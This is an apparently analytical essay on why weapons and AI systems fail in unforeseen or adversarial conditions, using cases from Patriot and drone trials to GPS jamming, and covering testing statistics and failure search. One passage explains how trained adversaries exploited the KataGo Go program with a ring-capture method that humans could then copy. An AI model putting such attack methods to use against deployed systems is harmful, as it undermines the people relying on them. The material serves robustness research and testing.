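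$$a=f+\frac{g}{\hat g}\,(a^*-\hat f).$$

If both estimates are right, the result is exactly $a^*$. But $f$ depends on the centre of gravity, which determines how far from the balance point the lift acts, and $g$ depends on how the weight is distributed. If only $\hat f$ is wrong, the aircraft's pitch response exceeds $a^*$ by $f-\hat f$, whatever manoeuvre the autopilot has chosen. Engineers normally add feedback, which can correct such errors only up to a limit. The method relies on an internal model of the machine, as the estimator in Doyle's counterexample does.

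Despite that similarity, the evidence does not support counting the crash as another example of an optimised controller with thin margins. Neither the company nor the Air Force has said how large the miscalculation was, whether the aircraft was carrying an unusual load, or whether the wrong value came from a coding mistake, a faulty input or a design decision. The public record does not show whether tuning was to blame, or even whether the aircraft was outside the conditions for which General Atomics had designed it.

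Alexander called the older autopilot "highly tuned". He seems to have meant that it had been refined over many years of flying, which is different from optimising a design for one assumed model of the world. Every flight with a new load or in new weather can expose an error in the model, and fixing it extends the conditions in which the autopilot works. This tuning should make a system less fragile, at least for the sort of flying it has already done. Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* reports that Air Force officials defended the loss of the YFQ-42A partly on similar grounds, as a risk worth taking in testing rather than in operations.

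### Drones and servers in the Mojave

Project Convergence is a series of large US Army experiments with new equipment. The sixth took place at Fort Irwin in California's Mojave Desert from July 20 to 29, 2026, and the Wall Street Journal published a critical article about it in October. On the day the article describes, temperatures approached 110 degrees Fahrenheit (43°C). Servers overheated, batteries ran flat and would not charge, and soldiers laid T-shirts soaked in ice water over failing antennas, according to ifeng's *奔向AI战争的美军，掉线了？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Journal's report. An Anduril drone meant to circle overhead had to land because of the heat. Its operator said a gust of wind could push it into a hillside and it lost its signal behind ridges.

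The organisers had expected this. An earlier test had taken place in rugged, dry country but in much milder weather. Before the July event, its director, Lt. Gen. Michael McCurry, told Breaking Defense (2026) that Fort Irwin's mountains would put new stress on communications. The Army also wanted to see how commercial equipment would cope with the heat. Equipment that fails under these conditions has failed outside the range its makers had mastered, but in a situation that the organisers foresaw.

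The Bolt-M, a small drone that explodes when its operator sends it at a target, overheated although Anduril said it had tested the drone in hot and cold conditions. The way soldiers used it may be part of the reason. Sgt. Ramontez Bennett told DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) that he mostly used it for reconnaissance, which meant keeping it in the air while he searched, and "the longer you keep it around in the air, it's gonna overheat". Like the Patriot at Dhahran, the drone was in use for longer than its main task required.

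Designing the drone to be light and cheap may have contributed to the failure. Anduril told DefenseScoop that it had limited the quality of the drone's sensors because better ones are often heavy or expensive, and a Bolt-M is meant to be expendable. The company did not say whether it had made a similar choice about cooling. Another drone at the exercise, the hybrid-electric Perimeter 8, had water cooling and worked day and night. But cooling adds weight, and scouts on foot were already leaving batteries behind because they could not carry them up the hills. One team tried to take 11 batteries for a single drone to its observation post on the first day, then took two after that.

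Soldiers flew many drones well short of their advertised range, but this doesn't necessarily mean the drones failed, partly because the soldiers shared the airspace with other aircraft and had only short windows for their flights. Some complaints are also disputed. Drones from Theiss UAV Solutions took ten minutes to launch after their batteries had charged, but the company's founder replied that three minutes is normal, that these drones were more than three years old, and that a lack of training or another company's radio can cause delays. The Army had kept manufacturers out of the training area so that soldiers would have to manage without their help, which made it hard to distinguish faults from operator error.

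Some of the equipment clearly succeeded. In the simulated battle, one platoon lost two of its armoured vehicles, then hid in a valley and used a drone to destroy enemy vehicles as they passed. A Shadow drone stayed connected while the opposing force tried to jam it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*. On the final day, the Army declared its new command network ready for more units, the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) reports. Its evaluators were still working on their results two weeks later.

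The drone operators the Journal's reporters watched flew by hand, without AI assistance, although the Army had presented the event as a look at an "AI-enabled battlefield". The exercise therefore tested batteries, antennas and cooling much more than algorithms. Autonomous weapons depend on those parts just as much, because even recognition software that works in all weather is useless on a drone that has had to land.

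### Warnings that somebody had

The table compares the cases and shows whether anyone is known to have had a warning before each failure. It leaves out Minab, where even the basic facts are uncertain.

| Case | What differed from the assumed conditions | Who had a warning | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhahran, 1991 | Running time, target speed | The Patriot Project Office, for two weeks | Ordinary fault |
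| Aircraft shot down, 2003 | Few missiles, thousands of friendly flights | The Army, from exercises and Hawley's research | Tuning for mass attack, with faulty identification equipment and weak links |
| Air Force recogniser | Sensor, viewing angle, number of missiles | Not reported | Missing data |
| Maven | Snow, poor visibility | Not reported | Unknown |
| YFQ-42A, 2026 | Actual weight and balance | Not reported | Miscalculation, reason unpublished |
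| Mojave, 2026 | Heat, wind, ridges, long flights | The exercise's director | Limits of the hardware, perhaps partly a trade-off with weight |

In half of the cases, somebody in the organisation knew about the problem in advance, although it was new to the software and often to the crew. Hawley had written a paper in 1992 on the risks of automated air defence, and after the shootdowns a member of the Army's investigating team told him that it "predicted everything that happened". In such cases, a better way to get warnings to the people who run the system may help more than a better algorithm.

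The conditions were ordinary: a battery running for four days, a camera pointing down instead of sideways, snow, and desert heat in July. None of them required an enemy who understood the system's weaknesses, unlike the Russian jamming that caused problems for the roughly 40 Ghost drones Anduril sent to Ukraine in 2022, as described in DroneXL's *Anduril Altius Drones Crash Twice* (2025).

Only the 2003 shootdowns fit the two-attack example reasonably well. The system was set up for one mix of events and faced a different mix in the war, but its tuning was only one of several causes.

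### A lopsided record

These cases cannot show how often military systems fail in unfamiliar conditions, because journalists and auditors investigate visible failures but rarely systems that worked in new conditions. Some rough counts are public. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft over 41,000 sorties in 2003, and the YFQ-42A's new autopilot had one crash in about 43 flights. But 43 flights are too few to estimate the autopilot's failure rate reliably.

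Secrecy keeps both failures and successes out of the public record. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and the published summary has only three pages of findings. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports that Patriot came close to shooting down friendly aircraft in 1991, but nobody can count these incidents because the American batteries ran without data recorders. For the YFQ-42A, the public has a one-sentence explanation from the company that built it. Apparent successes can also be doubtful. The Army and two MIT scientists had a long public dispute over how many Scuds Patriot stopped in 1991. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews that dispute.

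It is also hard to tell from a list of failures whether tuning makes weapons fragile, because the list includes no tuned systems that did not fail and no untuned systems that failed anyway. A fair test would put a highly tuned system and a less tuned one through the same unfamiliar conditions, as Çetinkaya and colleagues did in simulation. General Atomics' two autopilots may be the closest to such a test among these cases, but the company built them for different kinds of flying, and one had made about 16,000 times as many flights as the other.

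## What changes when an enemy creates the unexpected situation?

An enemy who discovers a weakness will try to exploit it as often as possible, so how rarely it came up in the past is a poor predictor of how much it will matter.

Let $p(c)$ be the frequency of condition $c$ and $L(c)$ the system's loss in that condition. If conditions arise by chance, the expected loss is

$$\sum_c p(c)\,L(c),$$

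so rare conditions hardly count. If a fully informed enemy picks the condition, the expected loss is

$$\max_{c\in C} L(c),$$

where $C$ is the set of conditions the enemy can bring about. The past frequencies no longer appear in the formula. An enemy who knew that a recogniser misses tanks on railway wagons, for example, would move tanks by rail wherever there was a track. The defender is then safe only to the extent that the enemy doesn't know the weakness or can't afford to exploit it.

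### One battery and two valleys

Suppose a commander has one air-defence battery, and enemy drones can fly through either of two valleys. The table gives invented figures for the share of drones the battery shoots down.

| | Drones come through the north | Drones come through the south |
|---|---|---|
| Battery in the north | 80% | 20% |
| Battery in the south | 40% | 80% |

In the past, 90 percent of raids came through the north. If that pattern continues, a battery in the north shoots down $0.9\times80+0.1\times20=74$ percent of the drones, and a battery in the south only 44 percent. A commander who optimises for past raids therefore keeps the battery in the north. Once the enemy notices and sends every raid through the south, the battery shoots down only 20 percent of the drones.

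The commander could instead choose at random each night, picking the north with probability $p$. The expected result is $80p+40(1-p)$ against a northern raid and $20p+80(1-p)$ against a southern one. At $p=0.4$ both are 56 percent, so the enemy cannot push the average below that. The commander cannot do better against a competent enemy, who can hold any defence to 56 percent by flying north 60 percent of the time. Game theorists call 56 percent the minimax value of this game.

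Randomising lowers the share of drones hit by 18 percentage points while the enemy keeps its old habit, and raises it by 36 when the enemy switches. It also puts the battery in the south on most nights, although most past raids came through the north. This is because the calculation doesn't use the records of past raids, and a battery in the south can still hit 40 percent of drones in the other valley, compared with 20 percent for one in the north.

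A strategy's exploitability is the amount by which the best opposing strategy can push its result below the minimax value. It is 36 points for a battery that always stays in the north, 16 for one that always stays in the south and zero for the random choice. The northern position does well against northern raids, but the enemy can predict it. Targeting software with fixed parameters is also predictable, because every copy normally gives the same answer to the same input. An enemy who captures one copy can experiment on it in private and learn how all the others will react.

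The random strategy works only if the enemy can't see the battery before choosing a route. If the enemy can see it, the commander's best option is to stay in the south and accept 40 percent. The guarantee also covers only the two valleys in the table, not a third route that nobody considered.

### A superhuman Go program that amateurs can help to beat

Nobody can compute exploitability exactly in a game as large as the board game Go, but researchers can find a lower limit for a given player by training an opponent to beat it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues did this for KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

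KataGo combines a neural network, which learned by playing against itself, with a search through possible continuations. Programmers measure the search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

Their attacking program, the adversary, trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could feed any position into KataGo's network and read the output, but it had no access to the network's parameters. The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass when the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule against passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

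Repeating the training against the patched program produced a second adversary that exploits a different weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It won 97 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still won 72 percent of 50 games. Its training used about 14 percent as much computing as KataGo's.

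The adversary plays Go poorly enough to lose to human amateurs. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99 percent for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the research team learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help, winning over 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. People have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way, so systems from different developers shared the weakness.

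KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo playing with little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it started winning again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The table shows how often newly trained adversaries won. The 27 percent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research by the institute FAR.AI.

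| Defence | Visits per move by the defender | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| More practice, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| More practice, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Still more practice, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, since most of these figures are far below 97 percent and the adversaries needed further training to reach them. But no defence held against a new adversary. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, which humans find about equally easy to counter. One new kind of attack made KataGo give away two stones for no reason and won 91 percent of games at 512 visits.

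*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar sequence in quantum computing. Researchers attacked a decoder, a program that works out which errors have occurred in a quantum computer. Retraining the decoder cut the original attacker's success rate from 91.2 to 16.2 percent but lowered its ordinary accuracy from about 96 to 94.5 percent. A new attacker then found a different weak point.

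Tseng and colleagues' tests on the May 2024 network appear to be the latest published ones of this kind, so it is unclear how well today's KataGo would resist such attacks. In ordinary play, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start, according to ifeng. Shin planned to avoid fights and hold territory, and he won the deciding game that way. The best human player thus needed two stones from KataGo to win by ordinary means, whereas an expert who knew the ring attack could give an earlier version nine stones and still win.

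A Go program should be easy to defend because an attacker can only make legal moves. Tseng and colleagues also note that performing well and resisting attack do not fundamentally conflict in Go, although they can in image recognition. An enemy in war has more options, but few armies can practise against an exact copy of an enemy's weapon as often as they like, as KataGo's adversaries could.

### Guided shells and Russian jamming

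Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers itself to coordinates entered before firing. The Kyiv Post explains that inertial sensors track the shell's motion and GPS satellites correct its estimated position. Without the satellites, small sensor errors build up. A constant error $b$ in the measured acceleration shifts the estimated position by $\tfrac12bt^2$ after $t$ seconds, so an error of 0.01 metres per second squared (an invented figure) grows to 32 metres in an 80-second flight. Excalibur can supposedly land within 4 metres of its target. An enemy can jam the satellite signals or send false ones, which can make the shell follow a wrong position.

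In *Too Critical to Fail*, Patt (2024) told a committee of the US Congress that the Excalibur artillery shell had a 70 percent success rate when Ukraine first used it. After six weeks the rate was 6 percent, because Russian forces had adapted their jamming. At those rates, a gun crew would have gone from firing about 1.4 shells per hit to about 17.

Patt took these figures from Jack Watling, a researcher at the British defence institute RUSI. Other accounts differ on the starting rate and the speed of the decline. A Washington Post story carried by the Sun Journal cites confidential Ukrainian assessments that the rate fell below 10 percent "over a period of months", after which Ukraine stopped using the shells. TurDef's *U.S. Weapons Lose Effectiveness Against Russian Jamming*, also drawing on the Post, puts the starting rate at more than 50 percent. The accounts agree on the cause and on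 a final rate below 10 percent. Other weapons had similar trouble. The Japan Times (2024) reported on Ukrainian research into Excalibur and a ground-launched guided bomb, and RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* discusses leaked American documents about GPS-guided bombs dropped from aircraft.

Tuning could produce a weakness like Excalibur's. While the satellites are available, a better inertial sensor adds little accuracy, so a designer who considered only cost and how accurate the shell is without jamming would leave the better sensor out. Excalibur's designers may not have reasoned this way. They may have accepted the risk knowingly, or had no better sensor that could survive being fired from a gun.

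### From the radio to the camera

A drone with onboard terminal guidance, like that of the Ukrainian module described earlier, needs no outside signals near the target. Its camera keeps the target in view and software steers the drone towards it. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) advises American forces to assume that connections will be poor or absent in most future operations, and lists such tracking among the ways AI could help. The Atlantic Council published the report with funding from several defence and AI companies.

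The benefit of terminal guidance depends on how much the enemy jams. Suppose a piloted drone hits its target 60 percent of the time if the link holds and never if it breaks, while terminal guidance hits 50 percent of the time after a break. If jamming breaks three quarters of the links, terminal guidance raises the overall success rate from 15 to 52.5 percent. If jamming breaks none, terminal guidance adds nothing. The enemy will also respond, for example by making vehicles harder to recognise. If that cuts terminal guidance's success rate to 20 percent, the overall rate falls to 30 percent, still twice the piloted drone's 15 percent.

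Any reported success rate for terminal guidance should therefore come with a date and a description of the enemy's countermeasures. Excalibur's initial rate may have been accurate at the time. The Carnegie Endowment's general finding about pilot involvement does not include such a rate.

Deception can also work against counter-drone systems. In September 2026, a small drone that flaps its wings and resembles a crow evaded sensors at a US Air Force exercise in California (Nieberg, 2026, *Drone built to look like bird evades detection in Air Force exercise*). This was the first test by its maker, Ornadyne, against other firms' detection systems. An Ornadyne co-founder said that both people and counter-drone systems can mistake the drone for a bird. The company has an interest in making that claim, but the Air Force also wrote in photo captions that the drone imitates a bird's flight on modern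 radars.

A detector has to ignore birds because there are so many of them. If 1,000 crows and one crow-like drone pass a base in a day, a detector that raised an alarm for every crow shape would be right once in 1,001 alarms. Making it more sensitive therefore wouldn't help, and the defender needs another way to tell the drone from the crows. The drone's designers have deliberately created the kind of overlap between classes that Tsipras and colleagues' proof depends on.

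### Placing forces where an enemy can see them

Commanders must also decide where to station aircraft, fuel and ammunition before a war, and an enemy may watch them do it. *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty* (Norris, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulates this problem with 20 military assets and five bases in the Indo-Pacific.

A simple "greedy" planner filled the most valuable bases first and left the fifth, Diego Garcia, empty. Placing assets at random scored 25 percent higher. The score multiplies the assets' readiness by the share of bases in use and divides by a measure of cost. Readiness and cost were the same under both plans, so the whole advantage came from defining the score to reward using five bases instead of four.

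The greedy plan's effective readiness was also 57 percent lower when the enemy targeted valuable bases than under a low, even threat. Much of that drop has little to do with placement, because the researchers also roughly tripled the threat. Even at Diego Garcia, the least valuable base, the threat would have averaged nearly 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.2 under the even threat.

The more relevant experiment compared two planners that use a forecast of possible attacks. The ordinary planner optimises for the forecast once. The robust planner then calculates how an enemy who saw the result would change its attacks, optimises again for those attacks, and repeats this up to ten times. If $p_s$ is the forecast probability of attack scenario $s$, the enemy changes it to

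$$\tilde p_s=(1-\lambda)\,p_s+\lambda\,\frac{h_s}{\sum_{s'}h_{s'}},$$

where $h_s$ measures how badly scenario $s$ would hit the chosen placement and $\lambda$ is the probability that the enemy observes it. The table gives the scores for an enemy who sees everything ($\lambda=1$).

| Forecast | Ordinary planner | Robust planner |
|---|---|---|
| Equal threat to all bases | 0.0645 | 0.0645 |
| Threat mainly to the most valuable base | 0.0645 | 0.0272 |
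| Threat to the two most valuable bases | 0.0645 | 0.0256 |
| Probably no attack, but a small chance of a devastating one on the most valuable base | 0.0224 | 0.0576 |

The robust planner scored 158 percent higher than the ordinary planner with the last forecast, which Norris and colleagues call deceptive. That forecast gave a 95 percent probability of no threat, so the ordinary planner put all 20 assets at one base, where the enemy could strike them together. With an equal threat, the robust planner gained nothing. With the other two forecasts, it scored about 58 and 60 percent lower than the ordinary planner. These losses, of 0.037 and 0.039 points, were slightly larger than the 0.035-point gain with the deceptive forecast, though Norris and colleagues call the losses "small".

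The losses arose because the robust planner kept replanning against the enemy's latest response. In the two-valley game, such a planner would put the battery in the north, expect the enemy to go south, move the battery south, expect the enemy to go north, and continue without settling. Stopping after a fixed number of rounds could leave the battery in the north, the worse place if the enemy can see it. Norris and colleagues suggest optimising directly for the least favourable response instead.

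When the enemy had at most a 75 percent chance of seeing the placement, the robust planner lost almost nothing with any forecast and still gained with the deceptive forecast. These results come from a single starting arrangement, so they show how such a method can succeed or fail but not how often it does either. In a later comparison covering the Indo-Pacific and Europe, the robust planner did no better against hostile scenarios than a planner that averaged over the forecast threats.

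### Can faster learning make up for fragility?

The defender can also adapt, perhaps faster than the enemy. Patt told Congress that a new weapon in Ukraine is most effective for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear, and that a radio needs reprogramming or replacement after about three months. Patt concluded that the armed forces should above all be able to change their software quickly. Ukrainian units that can reprogram their own drones reach about 50 percent "efficiency", while units that depend on companies and longer supply chains struggle to reach 20 percent. Units with their own programmers may also have better pilots or equipment, so quick updates may explain only part of the gap.

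A rough calculation shows when speed matters more than initial robustness. Suppose a fragile weapon hits 70 percent of its targets for six weeks, then 6 percent until an update restores it, and that this cycle keeps repeating. If each update takes $D$ weeks, the long-run average is

$$\frac{6\times70+D\times6}{6+D}\ \text{percent}.$$

That is 54 percent with two-week updates and 18 percent with half-yearly ones. If updates take more than ten weeks, the fragile weapon does worse than a sturdier one that never gets an update but still hits 30 percent of its targets under jamming. A sturdier weapon that also gets quick updates would do better than both.

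The Go experiments partly support the case for speed. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, and in their nine rounds the attacker's training took 18 times as much as the defender's. They suggest defences that keep updating while an adversary is still learning. But their defender had an exact record of every attack, whereas an army first has to find out why its weapons are missing their targets.

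Software updates also can't fix every weakness. A shell without a camera can't switch to steering by images. Ukraine couldn't upgrade Excalibur itself and had to ask the US Department of Defense to do it. The calculation assumes that a countermeasure appears only after six weeks of fighting, but an enemy who had prepared one in peacetime could save it for the first day of a major attack, when even a two-week update might come too late.

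## What can testing show about situations that were not foreseen?

Testers can show that a weapon rarely fails in situations like the ones they staged, but they can't count failures in situations nobody staged, including any surprise an enemy is holding back. They can still work out how much their result depends on the situations they chose, and search for failures in other situations.

### What a clean record proves

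Suppose a weapon completes $n$ independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of such a record is $(1-p)^n$. Testers usually rule out any $p$ that would make the record less than 5 percent likely, so the highest rate left is given by

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Three hundred trials without a failure support a failure rate of at most 1 percent, and 30,000 support a rate of at most 1 in 10,000. A single failure in $n$ trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about $4.7/n$. These limits assume that the trials are independent. Ten flights over the same valley on the same afternoon share the light, the wind and the crew, so they provide less evidence than ten independent flights.

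Live trials of expensive weapons fall far short of these numbers. The YFQ-42A, the uncrewed jet that crashed in April 2026, has since fired an AIM-120 missile over the Mojave Desert. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) notes that Anduril held a similar test in July. One successful shot shows that the aircraft and the missile can work together, but statistically it rules out only failure rates above 95 percent. The autopilot's record of one crash in about 43 flights is consistent with a crash rate of up to 11 percent.

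General Atomics changed the software after the crash, so strictly speaking those 43 flights are evidence about a different autopilot. The same problem affects any force that relies on quick updates to keep up with an enemy. If it updates its targeting software every two weeks and wants 30,000 new trials each time, it must run more than 2,000 a day, which is realistic only in simulation.

### When the mix of situations changes

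The $3/n$ rule holds only for the mix of situations in the trials. Suppose a weapon fails 0.1 percent of the time in tested conditions. In the war, 5 percent of its uses involve a new kind of situation, in which it fails 60 percent of the time. Its real failure rate is

$$0.95\times0.001+0.05\times0.6\approx0.031,$$

or 3.1 percent, which is 31 times the tested rate. More trials of the old kind wouldn't reveal this. Three million of them would only confirm the 0.1 percent more precisely. If testers could somehow draw their cases from the real war, 100 trials would have a 96 percent chance of producing at least one failure.

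There is a general limit on how far the two rates can differ. Let $P(s)$ be the share of situation $s$ in the tests, $Q(s)$ its share in the war and $f(s)$ the probability that the weapon fails in it. Then

$$\Bigl|\sum_s Q(s)f(s)-\sum_s P(s)f(s)\Bigr|\;\le\;\tfrac12\sum_s|Q(s)-P(s)|.$$

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the two mixes, which is the smallest share of test cases that someone would have to replace to turn the test mix into the wartime mix. At worst, each replacement turns a certain success into a certain failure, so the failure rate can't rise by more than the share replaced. In the example the distance is 5 percent, so the real rate could not have exceeded 5.1 percent. It was 3.1 percent because the weapon still worked in 40 percent of the new situations.

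A buyer can also use the bound to calculate the largest share of new cases a weapon can tolerate. If the requirement is a failure rate of at most 1 percent and the tested rate is 0.1 percent, the weapon meets the requirement as long as new cases make up no more than 0.9 percent of those it meets in war, even if it fails in every new case. If it fails in 60 percent of the new cases, the limit rises only to 1.5 percent.

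Nobody knows the distance in advance. Planners can estimate some of it, such as how many friendly aircraft will fly near a Patriot battery. But they can't assign a share to a situation that no one has thought of, and the enemy will choose $Q$ after studying the weapon. If the enemy can force every engagement into the new kind of situation, the distance is 100 percent and the bound is useless. Even after a war, the distance is hard to measure for a camera-based system, because two collections of photographs have practically no image in common, so someone has to decide which images count as the same situation. The bound also assumes that $f(s)$ is the same in the test as in the war, which may be false if $s$ is a category as broad as "snow".

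### Tests in deliberately different conditions

Engineers can set aside a whole country, season, sensor or type of vehicle for the test, instead of a random sample of images. Shaya did this with radar scenes, and accuracy fell sharply in the unfamiliar ones.

Much smaller differences between test conditions and real ones can also lower performance. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new photographs for a standard image test, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, although the models that did better on the original test mostly still did better. If scores drop this much when researchers try to reproduce a test, a test range in California that wasn't designed to resemble a front line is unlikely to match one closely.

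Conditions can also occur together, and ten conditions with three settings each, such as clear, hazy and foggy, give 59,049 combinations. In combinatorial testing, trials are chosen so that every pair of settings occurs at least once, which takes fewer than 20 trials in this case. These trials would expose a recogniser that always fails in snow at a steep angle, but could miss one that fails only when the lens is also dirty.

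Trials chosen from a list of conditions can't test for a condition missing from that list. Patriot's designers overlooked long running times, so no choice of trials from their list would have covered the failure at Dhahran. A test set also becomes less informative with repeated use, because developers who see their results will work on the weak spots until the score rises. The score then gives little information about performance in other conditions.

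### Raising the severity

A test at a single level of fog doesn't show how close the weapon is to its limit. Testers can instead increase a disturbance step by step and plot performance against severity. Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, turn such a curve into a measure of robustness. They shift each input $x$ by a disturbance of size $\epsilon$, written $p_\epsilon(x)$, and calculate the average cost $C$ of what the system $f$ then does. The robustness is the size of the set

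$$S=\{\epsilon\;:\;\mathbb{E}[C(f(p_\epsilon(x)))]<c\},$$

that is, of the range of disturbances in which the average cost stays below a chosen limit $c$. They apply the method to software for self-driving cars and to a system that warns of aircraft entering a runway at the wrong time.

The size of $S$ does not show how the system behaves at its limit. Consider two hypothetical detectors tested in fog, which is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, with a maximum acceptable error rate of 20 percent. The first has an error rate of 5 percent until the fog reaches 0.6, where it jumps to 50 percent. The second starts at 8 percent and rises steadily to 32 percent, crossing the limit at 0.5. The first is more robust by this measure. At a fog level of 0.7, however, it is wrong half the time and its crew has had no warning, while the second is wrong about a quarter of the time and its crew could see it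 getting worse. Testers should therefore report the error rate across the whole range of conditions.

With several disturbances, the size of $S$ also depends on how testers scale them, since there is no natural way to convert milliseconds of delay into metres of visibility. Likely and unlikely disturbances count equally towards that size. Each disturbance needs its own curve, because a system can tolerate one and fail under another. One of the controllers described earlier tolerated any increase in gain but became unstable with a tiny delay.

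Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) made severity curves common in image recognition with *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 kinds of distortion, including fog, snow and blur, each at five levels of severity. Image networks had become far more accurate over several generations, but the drop from that accuracy under distortion had hardly changed. Later networks scored better, partly because they were trained on distorted images. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interactions Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that such gains carried over poorly to distortions unlike those used in training. Good results in fog may therefore indicate how a network will perform in haze, but they are not evidence of how it will perform with a cracked lens.

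### Searching for failures automatically

A simulator can run far more trials than a test range, but random trials are a slow way to find rare failures. If a failure has a probability of one in a million, testers need about a million runs on average to see it once. Adaptive stress testing looks for such failures directly. A search program controls the disturbances in the simulator, such as gusts and sensor noise, and learns from each run how to push the system closer to failure. It tries to maximise

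$$\sum_t \log p(d_t\mid s_t)$$

over the sequences of disturbances $d_t$ that end in a failure, where $s_t$ is the state of the simulation at step $t$. The sum is the logarithm of the sequence's probability, so the program looks for the likeliest way to fail. If three gusts with a probability of 0.1 each would crash a drone, and so would one strong gust with a probability of 0.003, the program should report the strong gust, because the three gusts together have a probability of only 0.001. When a run ends without a failure, the program gets a penalty that depends on how narrowly the system escaped, which gives it something to learn from before it finds its first crash.

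*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2020) describes the method and its use on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, where it found the most likely paths to near mid-air collisions. The search doesn't need access to the system's internal workings. A variant looks for cases where one version of a system fails and another does not, which is useful after a software update.

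A similar search produced the adversary that beat KataGo. The adversary lost to the repaired KataGo at first, but beat it after further training. A search therefore has to be run again after each repair, and one that finds no failure is only as convincing as the effort put into it. A search also doesn't give a failure rate, because the program is designed to pick unusual runs.

An automated search can use only the disturbances in its simulator, so it cannot test a system against an enemy's new jammer until someone models it. The Pentagon office that oversees realistic weapons trials, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), acknowledges in *Test and Evaluation Resources* that rival powers develop weapons faster than the United States develops validated, detailed models of them. Recent programmes for electronic warfare on ships had only two validated threat models for their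 operational tests. An automated search through those two models could be very thorough and still miss most of what a ship would meet.

### Surprises hidden from the developers

In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called SAIL-ON to test how AI systems cope with changes their developers don't know about. Some teams built agents, and others devised surprises for them. The tasks included a version of Monopoly and a building game based on Minecraft. An agent first played ordinary rounds. Then, without warning, the evaluators changed the rules, the objects or the behaviour of other players, and left the change in place. They recorded any false alarms before the change, how many rounds the agent took to notice the change, and how much of its performance it recovered.

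This method comes closer to measuring resilience, as defined at the beginning, than the methods above, because it tests whether an agent notices and adapts to a change as well as whether it resists it. Evaluators can also tell the agent that something has changed. If it then recovers, its weakness is in noticing, but if it still fails, better alarms will not help.

*Learning to Operate in an Open World by Adapting Planning Models* (Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues, 2023) describes one such agent, built for the simple task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The agent compares what happens with what its internal model predicts. When they differ, it searches for changes to the model that would explain the difference, then plans with the revised model. It adapted very quickly to some kinds of change. But its designers had specified which parts of the model it could revise, so its success shows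 that it can identify which of several known quantities has changed. A change outside that list would be a much harder test.

If an agent copes with 30 different surprises, then by the $3/n$ rule it would probably fail on at most about 10 percent of surprises of the kind the test team invents. Running each surprise 1,000 times does not improve that figure, because $n$ is the number of different surprises. An enemy's engineers may invent very different ones, and they will know more about the weapon's weaknesses than an evaluator who picks changes without studying the weapon. Each surprise is also a valid test only once, since developers who have seen it can prepare for it.

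### Can software recognise what it has not seen?

If a weapon could reliably tell when a situation was unfamiliar, testers would not have to foresee every situation. Engineers build detectors that score how unusual each input is. They set a threshold that accepts, say, 95 percent of familiar inputs, then count how many inputs from some other source the detector flags.

How well a detector of unfamiliar images performs in a test depends heavily on where the unfamiliar images come from. One kind of detector uses a model trained to estimate how probable an image is, and treats improbable images as unfamiliar. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained such models on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models then rated photographs of house numbers as more probable than images of the kind they were trained on. A detector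 based on that score would have treated the house numbers as familiar.

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that without assumptions about the unfamiliar inputs, no learning method can be sure of approaching the best possible detector, however much familiar data it has. One reason is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose all the vehicles in the training data are between 6 and 8 metres long, and the enemy's new vehicles are between 7 and 12. Whether the detector should raise an alarm at 7.5 metres depends on how many new vehicles have that length. The training data contain no new vehicles, so the detector can't learn the answer from them. The paper also finds conditions under which such detection can be learned, for example when the number of possible inputs is finite, familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, and the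 detector is sufficiently flexible. Detectors can still be useful, but the theorem means that a good test result against one kind of unfamiliar input doesn't guarantee a good result against another.

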